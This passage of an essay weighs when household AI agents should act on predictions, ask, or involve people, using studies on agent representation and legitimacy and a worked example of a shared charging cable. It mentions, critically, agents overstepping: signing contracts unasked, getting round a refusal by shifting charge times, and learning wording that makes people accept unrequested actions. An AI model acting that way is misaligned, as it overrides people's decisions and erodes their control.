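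They recommend asking for a decision once, accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praising an option while asking someone to choose. The agent had praised an option in 45% of its requests. These rules take little effort to follow, so they seem worth adopting before anyone has settled the causal question. If Ruth says she wants to think about the 40% reserve, the agent can leave the question where she will find it. *Reflective Agency*, a study of six AI journaling apps, raises a related concern that too much automation can erode people's agency in the process meant to help them reflect.

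### Participation in name only

A company can ask people for their views without giving them any influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation washing" in 2020. Steingrüber and Baum make a similar point about procedures that are democratic in name only. If residents settled the charging rule with a knockout bowling tournament, everyone would have taken part, but what the losers wanted would have had no effect on the rule.

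Several signs suggest that participation is nominal:

- **People don't know they are taking part.** A company may describe clicks and ratings as feedback on its values, although users were only trying to get an answer.
- **The organisers have fixed the options.** The neighbours might get to choose between two prices for going first, with no way to propose taking turns.
- **No answer would change the plan.** Organisers can guard against this by writing down beforehand what result would make them do something different.
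- **Nobody can trace what happened to a contribution.** Publishing the statements, the votes and the final principles helps, but people also need to know whether the principles changed the system.
- **People can't revise what they said.** Fell distinguishes processes that merely record someone's preferences from those that let the person review, update and own the result.

Even a process with none of these faults can leave people out. The sample for Anthropic's constitution consisted of American adults, but people in many other countries also use chatbots. Fell recruited from people who already answer online surveys, and a third of those he invited completed the study. He also points out that his agents represented individuals, although a tariff affects a whole household. Ruth could therefore design an excellent agent of this kind without any input from Daniel.

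Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people whom a decision could harm most should sometimes have more weight, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. In the case of Ruth's street, one of those people is Daniel's mother. She lives forty miles away, has no account with the supplier and has never used the agent, so a vote of the seven households would leave her out. The organisers would learn about her only if they asked who depends on each car before they drew up the list of voters.

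## Comparing prediction and participation by experiment

Voting on a charging rule or helping to design an agent takes time. That time is harder to justify if a good prediction would leave people just as content with the result and with how it came about. Researchers can test whether it would by giving people different amounts of say in the same kind of decision and comparing their reactions. A few experiments have come close to this test, but each leaves out something important.

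### What to hold fixed and what to measure

Suppose a company asks one group of households how they want charging handled and does what they ask, while its agent decides for another group from their records. If the first group is happier, it could be because they learned more about the tariff, thought about it longer, got a result closer to what they wanted, or liked having a say. To isolate the effect of having a say, the company would have to give both groups the same facts, the same time to think and equally welcome results. It should also keep its predictions hidden, since experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggest that people choose differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice.

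A process can do well on one measure and badly on another, so several are worth taking:

- How closely the result matches the view the person stated beforehand.
- How satisfied the person is, with separate questions about the result and the process.
- How the person rates its procedural justice, meaning the fairness of the way someone reached the decision, whatever the decision was.
- Whether the person changed their mind along the way.
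- Whether they still approve weeks or months later.

The match with earlier views is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but it can be misleading. If Ruth learns something in a discussion and changes her mind, a result that follows her new view will look like a failure.

### Speaking, being represented, or informing a single AI

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 American adults to help divide budgets for AI policy among four priorities. On deepfakes, for example, the money could go to detection tools, public education, penalties or removing fake images of people. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

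- **Speaking themselves.** The participant joined a text discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. Another AI, the policy writer, drafted a budget and revised it as the discussion went on.
- **Being represented.** An agent interviewed the participant about the topic, then spoke for them in a discussion of the same kind.
- **Giving input to a single AI.** The policy writer interviewed the participant, took account of four interviews with invented people, and worked out a budget alone.

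At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. The average was 7.6 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for having a representative, and 6.1 for just giving input to a single AI.

Anthis and colleagues also took ratings during and after each process. The table gives the advantage of speaking and the advantage of being represented, each over the single AI and in standard deviations. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the gap between the single AI and speaking that the representative closed.

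| Measure | Being represented | Speaking | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Procedural justice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

Anthis and colleagues give 82% for procedural justice, presumably from unrounded figures. Their summary reports the two highest of the four percentages, this one and the 68%. The 40% is the least certain because it is the ratio of two small effects.

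These percentages also depend on the baseline. On the 10-point scale, being represented closed 0.8 of a 1.5-point gap, or 53% (this differs slightly from the table because the means are rounded). Suppose a process that took no input had scored 5. Measured from that score, being represented would close 1.9 of 2.6 points, or 73%, although people would rate it the same.

The difference in procedural justice between speaking and being represented was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12), so the two could be equal, or speaking could have a modest advantage. Only one of the questionnaire's five items was about the participant's influence over the result. The other four were about whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. Someone could rate a representative highly on all four and still feel that they had lost influence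 over the result.

Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately, and differences in how accurate they thought their agents were explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. The gap could arise because people value speaking for themselves, though they may also just find it more interesting to take part in a conversation than to have someone else do it. Some participants complained that they had no agency, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Others, when speaking for themselves, found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

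Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this change is probably random variation in people's answers, but that should affect both processes about equally, so speaking seems to have changed people's minds slightly more. The 13.9-point change also means that by the end of the discussion, many participants no longer held quite the view they had given their agent in the interview.

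The experiment has several limits as a test of prediction against participation. The other people in the discussions were AI agents, so the experiment can't show how participants would have felt about debating with their neighbours. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants were evenly split between preferring that and preferring to have an agent represent them. Every process began by taking some input, so none relied on prediction alone. The budgets had no real consequences, the researchers did not assign the results at random, and nobody asked the participants again later.

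The representatives had also just interviewed people about the topic, which an agent acting on a prediction might not do. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where agents write opinions for their users. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their stored memory of a user had an average similarity of 0.745 to others on the same question, compared with 0.649 after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and the users interviewed may have been unusual. Still, people might not be as satisfied with an agent that skipped the interview as they were with the representatives in Anthis and colleagues' experiment.

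### Agreement with the result

People may call a process fair partly because they like what it decided. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four controversial posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers chose each decision at random and attributed it to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then rated the process on five questions, including ones about trust and impartiality, which were combined into a total score with a 20-point range.

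Agreement with the decision mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who agreed most strongly with a decision than among those who disagreed most strongly. The largest difference between processes was 1.8 points, which separated the expert panel from the algorithm. The expert panel also scored higher than the jury, even though the jury gave ordinary users a role.

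This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of agreement, because it sets the two ends of a five-point scale against a simple change of process. A one-point increase in agreement had an effect of about 1.9 points, roughly the same as replacing the algorithm with experts. The researchers had also picked posts that divided people. More importantly, the participants had no part in any of the decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the result matters more to bystanders than who made the decision, but it doesn't show that the result matters more than having a say oneself.

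A field experiment in Indonesia suggests that having a say can matter a great deal to people even when it hardly changes the result. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 villages to choose development projects either through meetings of representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied, expected greater benefits and were more willing to contribute. The evidence is strong because the villages were choosing real projects, such as roads and water supplies. However, both methods involved the public to some extent, so the experiment only compares a wider say with a narrower one. Villagers whose project was chosen by an accurate prediction might have reacted differently from either group.

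### Having a say for its own sake

People might value having a say only because it lets them correct mistakes. If so, they should value it less as predictions improve. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States, who chose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The researchers varied other features separately, such as whether a rejected applicant could ask a human to look again.

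On average, the right to appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. This effect hardly changed when the share of qualified applicants the system rejected rose from 10% to 30%, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 3 points. If the effect were proportional to the error rate, it would have grown from about 8 points to about 23.

So people don't seem to value an appeal in simple proportion to the mistakes it could correct. They may want to be able to challenge a decision about themselves however good the system is. Wang and colleagues point out other explanations. For example, applicants may doubt that appeals work in a company whose system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. The choices were also hypothetical, and an appeal cost nothing. But earlier research that they cite found that voicing an opinion made people judge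 a procedure fairer even when it was too late to affect the decision, which supports the first explanation.

People may also want more control than is good for their results. In *Choose Your Agent* by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, the same AI model could advise them, comment on their plans or act as a delegate that traded for them. When asked which they would want next time, 44% chose the adviser and only 19% chose the delegate. Only groups with access to the delegate seemed to earn more than groups in an earlier experiment without AI, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

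The reason seems to be that people toned down or ignored the adviser's proposals, which were better than their own. They were also short of time, because the model took about 10 of the 60 seconds they had for each turn. The game especially favoured delegation because the researchers had told each player what the chips were worth to them, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Most people still didn't choose the delegate, which suggests that an experiment should record how well people do separately from which process they prefer.

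### Tests that researchers have proposed

Low and colleagues describe a test that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this test, an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same decision as it would have with the person there. The test is sensible, but an agent can pass it by luck. If six of the seven households on Ruth's street want to take turns charging, an agent could misreport any one household's view and the street would still take turns. The test also measures only the decision, so it can't detect anything people lose by not taking part.

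Kanwal and Tran's constraint of reflective endorsement amounts to another test. Their model also separates the agent's action from the way its designers have it present options and ask for input, so an experiment can change one and hold the other fixed. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, distinguishes dissatisfaction with mistakes in the agent's work from dissatisfaction with actions that go beyond what the user thought they had authorised, so a follow-up needs a question about each.

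### Separating being asked from getting what one wants

To find out how much being asked matters, researchers could vary it independently of whether people get what they want. A trial of car charging might work like this:

1. Recruit households that agree to let the trial pick one of four charging schedules for them for six months. They can leave at any time.
2. Give every household the same facts, and find out in a survey which schedule it likes best.
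3. Choose half the households at random and invite them to request a schedule, explaining that a draw will grant half of the requests. Tell the others that an agent will choose for them. For a random half of these, the agent picks the favourite from the survey, and for the rest it picks something else.
4. The next day, and again after six months, ask everyone whether they approve of their schedule and whether they mind how the trial chose it. Include the households that left.

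The trial needs more than two schedules. With two, granting half of the requests would give a household an equal chance of getting either schedule, whichever it requested. With four, a household has a 50% chance of getting the schedule it requests and about a 17% chance of getting each of the others.

This creates four groups, depending on whether the trial asked a household and whether the household got its favourite. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% approval in one group and 70% in another, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

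*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Four groups of 290 make 1,160 households, with one person answering for each. If three in ten drop out, as in the European follow-up of psychiatric patients, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,660 households.

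Suppose the share who approve after six months turns out as follows. These figures are invented.

| | Got their favourite | Got another schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Trial asked them | 90% | 70% |
| Trial did not ask them | 80% | 50% |

An agent that never asks and picks the favourite 90% of the time would get 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77% approval. One that always asks and does as people say would get 90%, assuming they react as they did when the draw granted their request. An agent that always picked the favourite without asking would get 80%, so better predictions could close only 3 points of the 13-point gap, and the other 10 come from people being asked.

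A gap like this among households that got their favourite schedule would be the best evidence for participation, especially if it lasted six months. Better prediction couldn't close the gap, because these households already have the schedule they wanted. The case for prediction would be strong if, after six months, being asked made almost no difference, even to whether people minded how the trial had chosen their schedule. Developers could then concentrate on making predictions more accurate.

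Showing that a difference is negligible takes more people than detecting a large one. Wang and colleagues decided in advance the largest change they would count as negligible, then tested whether their data ruled out anything larger. With a limit of 5 percentage points and approval around 80%, the charging trial would need about 1,100 households that are asked and 1,100 that aren't.

Being asked might instead matter only to households that didn't get their favourite. That would suggest it helps people accept disappointment, which is more relevant to a shared cable, where somebody has to give way, than to Ruth's own tariff. In the invented table, being asked adds 20 points for disappointed households and 10 for the others. Reliably detecting the 10-point difference between these effects would take about 560 households in each of the four groups.

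A gap that appeared the next day but vanished by spring would be harder to interpret. People might never have minded much, or they might have got used to a decision they had good reason to resent. The trial would also probably underestimate how much people mind when an agent acts without permission, because every household had agreed to take part. Ruth never agreed to anything like that, and researchers can't ethically recreate her situation by signing real contracts for people without their knowledge.

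### Why perceived legitimacy is not enough

Even a perfect version of this trial would measure only perceived legitimacy, people's acceptance of someone's authority to decide. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from whether the authority is justified. Their results indicate that if two people saw the same expert panel remove the same post, the one who agreed with the removal would tend to rate the panel as more legitimate, even though the panel's right to remove the post would be the same in both cases.

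Companies can also make their decisions seem more legitimate without giving anyone more say. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored an interactive display of other people's experiences and the predicted support for the policies saw the decisions as more legitimate. They may have had a good reason, since the display also helped them understand people who disagreed with them. However, a company could show people a similar display after making a decision it had no right to make. It could also invite comments after deciding, and the earlier research on voice suggests that many people would then think the procedure fairer.

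The risk is greater if a company makes approval its agent's target. The essay *legitimate deliberation* argues that a system searching for what people are most likely to endorse would probably exploit some flaw in how they endorse things. An agent trained to score well in the charging trial might learn which wording makes people stop minding that it acted without asking them.

High approval in the trial also wouldn't give the agent permission to act for the households that objected. But the company could end the trial by asking each household whether it wants the agent to make such choices in future, and then rely on actual consent instead of average approval.

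## Deciding when to act, when to ask and when to involve people further

A household agent makes dozens of small decisions a day, and Ruth would soon stop using one that asked her about all of them. Asking takes up her attention, and the couple may lose money while the agent waits for a reply. Suppose that asking would prevent any mistake, because Ruth would read the question and give an answer she'd stand by. The agent should then ask whenever

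*p* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that she would disapprove of the action, *h* is the harm it would do in that case, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Say there is a 5% chance that she would disapprove, and asking costs £2. If an unwanted action would cost her £200, the expected loss from acting without asking is £10, so the agent should ask. If it would cost her £10, the expected loss is 50p, so the agent should act. The two options break even when an unwanted action would cost her £40.

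Sometimes it is better neither to act nor to ask. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that Ruth would want an offer worth £15 to her, asking gains her £1.50 on average but costs £2, so the agent should leave her alone.

The calculation also depends on the 5% being right. For a harm of £30, the agent should act if one person in twenty objects and ask if one in ten does. Its maker therefore needs to check how often people object when the agent estimates a 5% chance that they will.

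### What the sum leaves out

A contract in Ruth's name needs her agreement even if getting out of it would cost her only £10, because signing is a matter of her sovereignty. The agent should check whether a decision is hers before calculating expected losses, since her right to decide doesn't shrink as the agent's predictions improve. Adding £100 to the harm whenever the agent decides without her wouldn't reliably protect that right. At a 5% chance of disapproval, the expected loss would be £5.50 and the agent would ask, but if better predictions cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to £1.10 and the agent would sign.

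Irreversible harms are a problem because the agent may have misjudged how bad they are. Suppose it could free up space on Ruth's phone by deleting 4,000 old photos. It estimates a 0.1% chance that she would mind and a harm of £1,000 if she did, so the expected loss is £1. If the photos are worth far more to her, the agent learns this too late. It could instead move them to an archive and learn how much she values them while she can still get them back.

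The agent can add Daniel's losses to *h*, but that gives him no say. Adding them also undermines the assumption that asking would prevent the mistake. If midnight charging suits Ruth but not Daniel, she will say yes when asked, and he will still have the problem.

The agent can also change *p* by influencing the person who will judge its decision. If 5% of people would object to a new schedule in October but only 0.5% still object in April, the expected loss from a £200 mistake falls from £10 to £1, although the schedule is no better. Some of that approval is induced endorsement, so the estimate of *p* should come from people who haven't yet lived with the change.

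Doing the same thing in a million homes doesn't change whether acting or asking is better, because it multiplies the harm from acting and the time spent asking equally. If acting does £10 of harm to each of the 50,000 households that object, the total is £500,000, while asking all million households would take £2 million worth of people's time. But the households that object are unlikely to be a random selection. If the agent misjudges people who work nights, it will probably misjudge them again, so its mistakes will keep affecting the same homes. The harms can also interact, as when every car on a street starts charging at midnight.

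On the other hand, a company making one choice for a million homes can afford to survey some of them first. Suppose it asks 1,000 households, at a cost of £2,000, and finds that 80 include someone who works nights. Those 80 account for 40 of the 50 objectors. The company could then ask only the 80,000 such households among the million, for £160,000, and act without asking in the rest, where 10,000 objectors would lose a total of £100,000. The total is £262,000, about half the loss if it asked nobody.

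### Arrangements between acting and asking

Ruth could answer many questions at once by giving the agent standing permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which users define what agents may do on their own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before an agent acts.

Standing permission is actual consent, but it covers only the person who gave it and what that person had in mind. "Switch tariffs when it saves money" might seem to allow a two-year contract with an exit fee, which Ruth never imagined. Permission can also go out of date. If Ruth gave it in January and Daniel's mother fell ill in March, the agent is relying on a decision Ruth might no longer make. A narrower permission would go wrong less often. It might cover only electricity, rule out exit fees and contracts longer than a year, keep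 the battery above 40%, and end in June unless she renews it.

The agent could instead announce what it is about to do and give her three days to object. But people stay silent for different reasons. Suppose 5% of households would object, but only 60% of households open the message in time. The company hears from 3%, and another 2% get a change they would have refused. Its records will make it look as if 97% had no objection. The agent should therefore treat an unopened notice as if it had never asked. Even when someone opens the notice, their silence is a poor basis for a contract because they haven't signed anything.

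Making an action easy to reverse reduces the harm only if Ruth finds out in time. Suppose the £200 mistake from before takes £5 worth of trouble to undo. If nine people in ten notice in time, the average harm is 0.9 × £5 + 0.1 × £200, or £24.50. With a 5% chance of disapproval, the expected loss is £1.23, and the agent can act. If only eight in ten notice, the expected loss is £2.20, and it should ask. Reversing an action may also leave some of its effects in place. The man whose Muse agent arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace could have cancelled the pickup, but the buyer would still have had his address.

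Ruth could also hold a review twice a year of everything the agent does. This gives her a regular chance to change the rules, but by then she will be judging arrangements she has got used to. It would help her to consider what she would choose if she were starting today and switching were no trouble. She should also consider separately whether she minds how the agent has been making decisions.

Between reviews, Ruth could challenge the agent's decisions if she had a record of what it did, what it predicted and what evidence it used. The record should also list the offers the agent decided not to mention, because she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. Most people won't read such a record, so somebody independent of the company should check a sample. Daniel should be able to see the entries that affect him. A successful challenge should change what the agent does next.

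### People who can't answer and people who have said no

Suppose Ruth is sedated in hospital for several weeks when the electricity contract runs out. If nobody acts, the supplier will charge a default price that is £60 a month higher. The agent should first look for a decision she has already made, such as a standing permission, and then for someone entitled to decide for her, possibly Daniel. A forecast of her wishes could help him, much as a patient preference predictor could help a relative.

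If there is no such person, the agent can act on the forecast, but it should take the smallest step that prevents the loss. That might be a monthly contract at the old price, even if a year's contract is £10 a month cheaper. It should tell her as soon as she is well enough. The agent also mustn't create these emergencies itself, which it could do with almost any decision by holding back its request until Ruth was on a flight.

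If Ruth has said no, the sum no longer applies, however sure the agent is that she would be glad later. The agent can tell her once about a fact she seems to have missed, such as the 40% reserve, and should then accept her answer. It shouldn't get the same result by another route, for example by starting the charge ten minutes later each week until it starts at midnight. The agent has a reason to ask again if the supplier doubles the saving, but not if the agent has merely found a more persuasive way to put the question.

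### What people say they want

People seem more willing to take advice from an AI system than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to set up three AI advisers for each person. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option but gave different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

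After reading the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, participants considered new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close, giving money to charity or screening job applicants. For each task, they could choose one adviser or none.

| What the adviser would do | Share of choices in which people wanted no adviser |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for the person to check | 27% |
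| Act for the person | 38% |

The drafting tasks were different, but people considered the same six tasks for advice and for action, so the 26-point gap between those two can't come from the tasks. People with stronger values were also more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

When people did let an adviser act, they showed no clear preference among the three. All three advisers were always available, so the study can't show how many more people would have refused if the only one on offer had been a bad match. This leaves open whether matching someone's values does much to earn permission to act. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants didn't see what the advisers would do in the new tasks. Still, people let some adviser act in 62% of these choices, so an agent that always asked would annoy many of them.

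For advice on the original dilemmas, participants most often chose the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite option. They did so 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their inferred preference. Some may have agreed with the opposite option, since Park and colleagues inferred which option people's values favoured without asking them what they would do. But the result gives some reason to think that when Ruth asks for advice, the agent should include the best case against what it expects her to decide.

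In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed an existing survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI language model should behave. They put 18% of respondents in a category for people who opposed AI that influences its users. Some of these people wanted the model to "leave the decision to the human", but others objected only to political or commercial bias, so the share who asked to make their own decisions was probably well below 18%.

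The rest weren't necessarily happy to hand decisions over. The answers averaged 40 words, and many people may have taken it for granted that they would decide. About 12% wanted the model to adapt to the user or the situation, and a few of these wanted it to know what they did online, which would help an agent predict them. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, only one African country was represented, and the question didn't mention agents that sign contracts. The survey is good evidence that some people raise the issue without prompting, but it can't show how many care about it.

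### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on when a model should act on a prediction. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the new guidance on context and human agency.

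| Developer | Rule | Course it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Respect users' right to decide about their own lives, while raising any concerns | Leaving the decision to Ruth |
| Anthropic | Accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" | Acting on a prediction |
| Anthropic | Ask if a request is truly ambiguous, but don't check in more than a simple task needs | Asking only when in doubt |
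| Anthropic | Hold actions that nobody requested to a higher standard | Asking before taking the initiative |
| OpenAI | Use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer | Acting on a prediction |
| OpenAI | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Involving Ruth |
| OpenAI, for dots | Let users define what an agent may do on its own | Standing permission |

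Anthropic's rule about reliance is the clearest case of anticipated endorsement. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. But after two years with the agent, Ruth may be unable to imagine choosing a tariff herself, and would endorse relying on the agent partly for that reason. Askell and Carlsmith limit the rule where someone has said they want to improve their own abilities, or where dependence doesn't seem to be in their interest. An agent could make more use of the first limit by asking Ruth at the start what she wants to keep doing herself.

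They also use hypothetical consent to define deception as trying to create a false belief that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't if they understood what was happening. This seems safer than using it to justify signing Ruth's contract, because here the prediction that she would refuse rules out an action.

Askell and Carlsmith use the example of financial advisers to explain why unrequested actions need a higher standard. An adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. This supports asking Ruth, but the example involves only bad investments, so it doesn't settle how to judge an adviser who makes a good one unasked. Askell and Carlsmith also want models to consider how reversible a harm is and how many people it affects, and to refuse to cause severe or irreversible harm even if a user asks for it.

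OpenAI has long expected its models to use some initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in details that their instructions leave out, while carefully controlling the effects on the real world. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) sought to limit the damage from mistakes partly by having models express uncertainty and give users the information to decide for themselves.

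The rules about context and human agency can conflict. Ruth's bills and messages suggest that she would like the tariff, but if the agent signs on that basis, she has no chance to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is much like the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have answers that are clear for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

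### A procedure and three cases

The household agent could work down this list, moving on whenever a line doesn't settle what to do:

1. If someone has refused a thing that is theirs to refuse, don't do it.
2. If nobody entitled to decide can answer in time, take the smallest step that prevents serious loss, and tell them afterwards.
3. If the action would bind other people, involve them as well.
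4. If someone's answer depends on how they hear the facts, go through the facts with them and give them time.
5. If the action commits someone to a contract, gives away private information or is hard to undo, ask, unless a current permission covers it.
6. Otherwise, compare *p* × *h* with *c*, and keep a record.

In the first case, the supplier wants a meter reading by midnight. Ruth has given the agent access to the account, nobody has objected to it sending readings, and she could correct a wrong one tomorrow. If there is a 2% chance that she would mind and £10 is at stake, the expected loss is 20p. The agent sends the reading and records that it did.

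In the second case, the new tariff would save £300 a year after allowing for the reserve. The agent should ask both Ruth and Daniel before signing, because the contract would be in Ruth's name and Daniel drives the car at night. The calculation alone would favour signing without asking, since the agent is 95% sure that the couple would agree and they could cancel within a fortnight with about £10 worth of trouble. A short message is enough, because they would agree whichever fact they heard first. When the saving was only £165 and their answer depended on the order, the agent should have given them both facts together and let them talk before asking for a decision.

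The third case is collective. Late one evening, the agents on Ruth's street work out that all seven cars will start charging at midnight. Together the chargers would draw 49 kilowatts, but the cable can spare only 28. Most of the neighbours are asleep. For one night, the agents can give the full 7 kilowatts to the man who has to be at the dialysis clinic by six, and 3.5 to each of the other six cars. By five, each of the six will have gained 17.5 units, about two and a half times what Ruth and Daniel's car uses on an average day. In the morning, they tell everyone what they did.

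This arrangement shouldn't become permanent just because nobody complains. The households should choose a lasting rule themselves, within whatever limit the network's operator sets. The agents can narrow the options to a few workable proposals by predicting which ones each household would dislike, as long as anyone can add another. Before the households choose, somebody should find out who else depends on each car and ask those people, including Daniel's mother, what they need.

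One household may still reject the rule that the others adopt. Ruth's refusal of her own tariff is final, but a single household can't have a veto over a shared cable, because somebody has to give way. The others owe that household their reasons, a way to challenge the rule if the household's circumstances change, and another vote on a fixed date, perhaps after the first winter.
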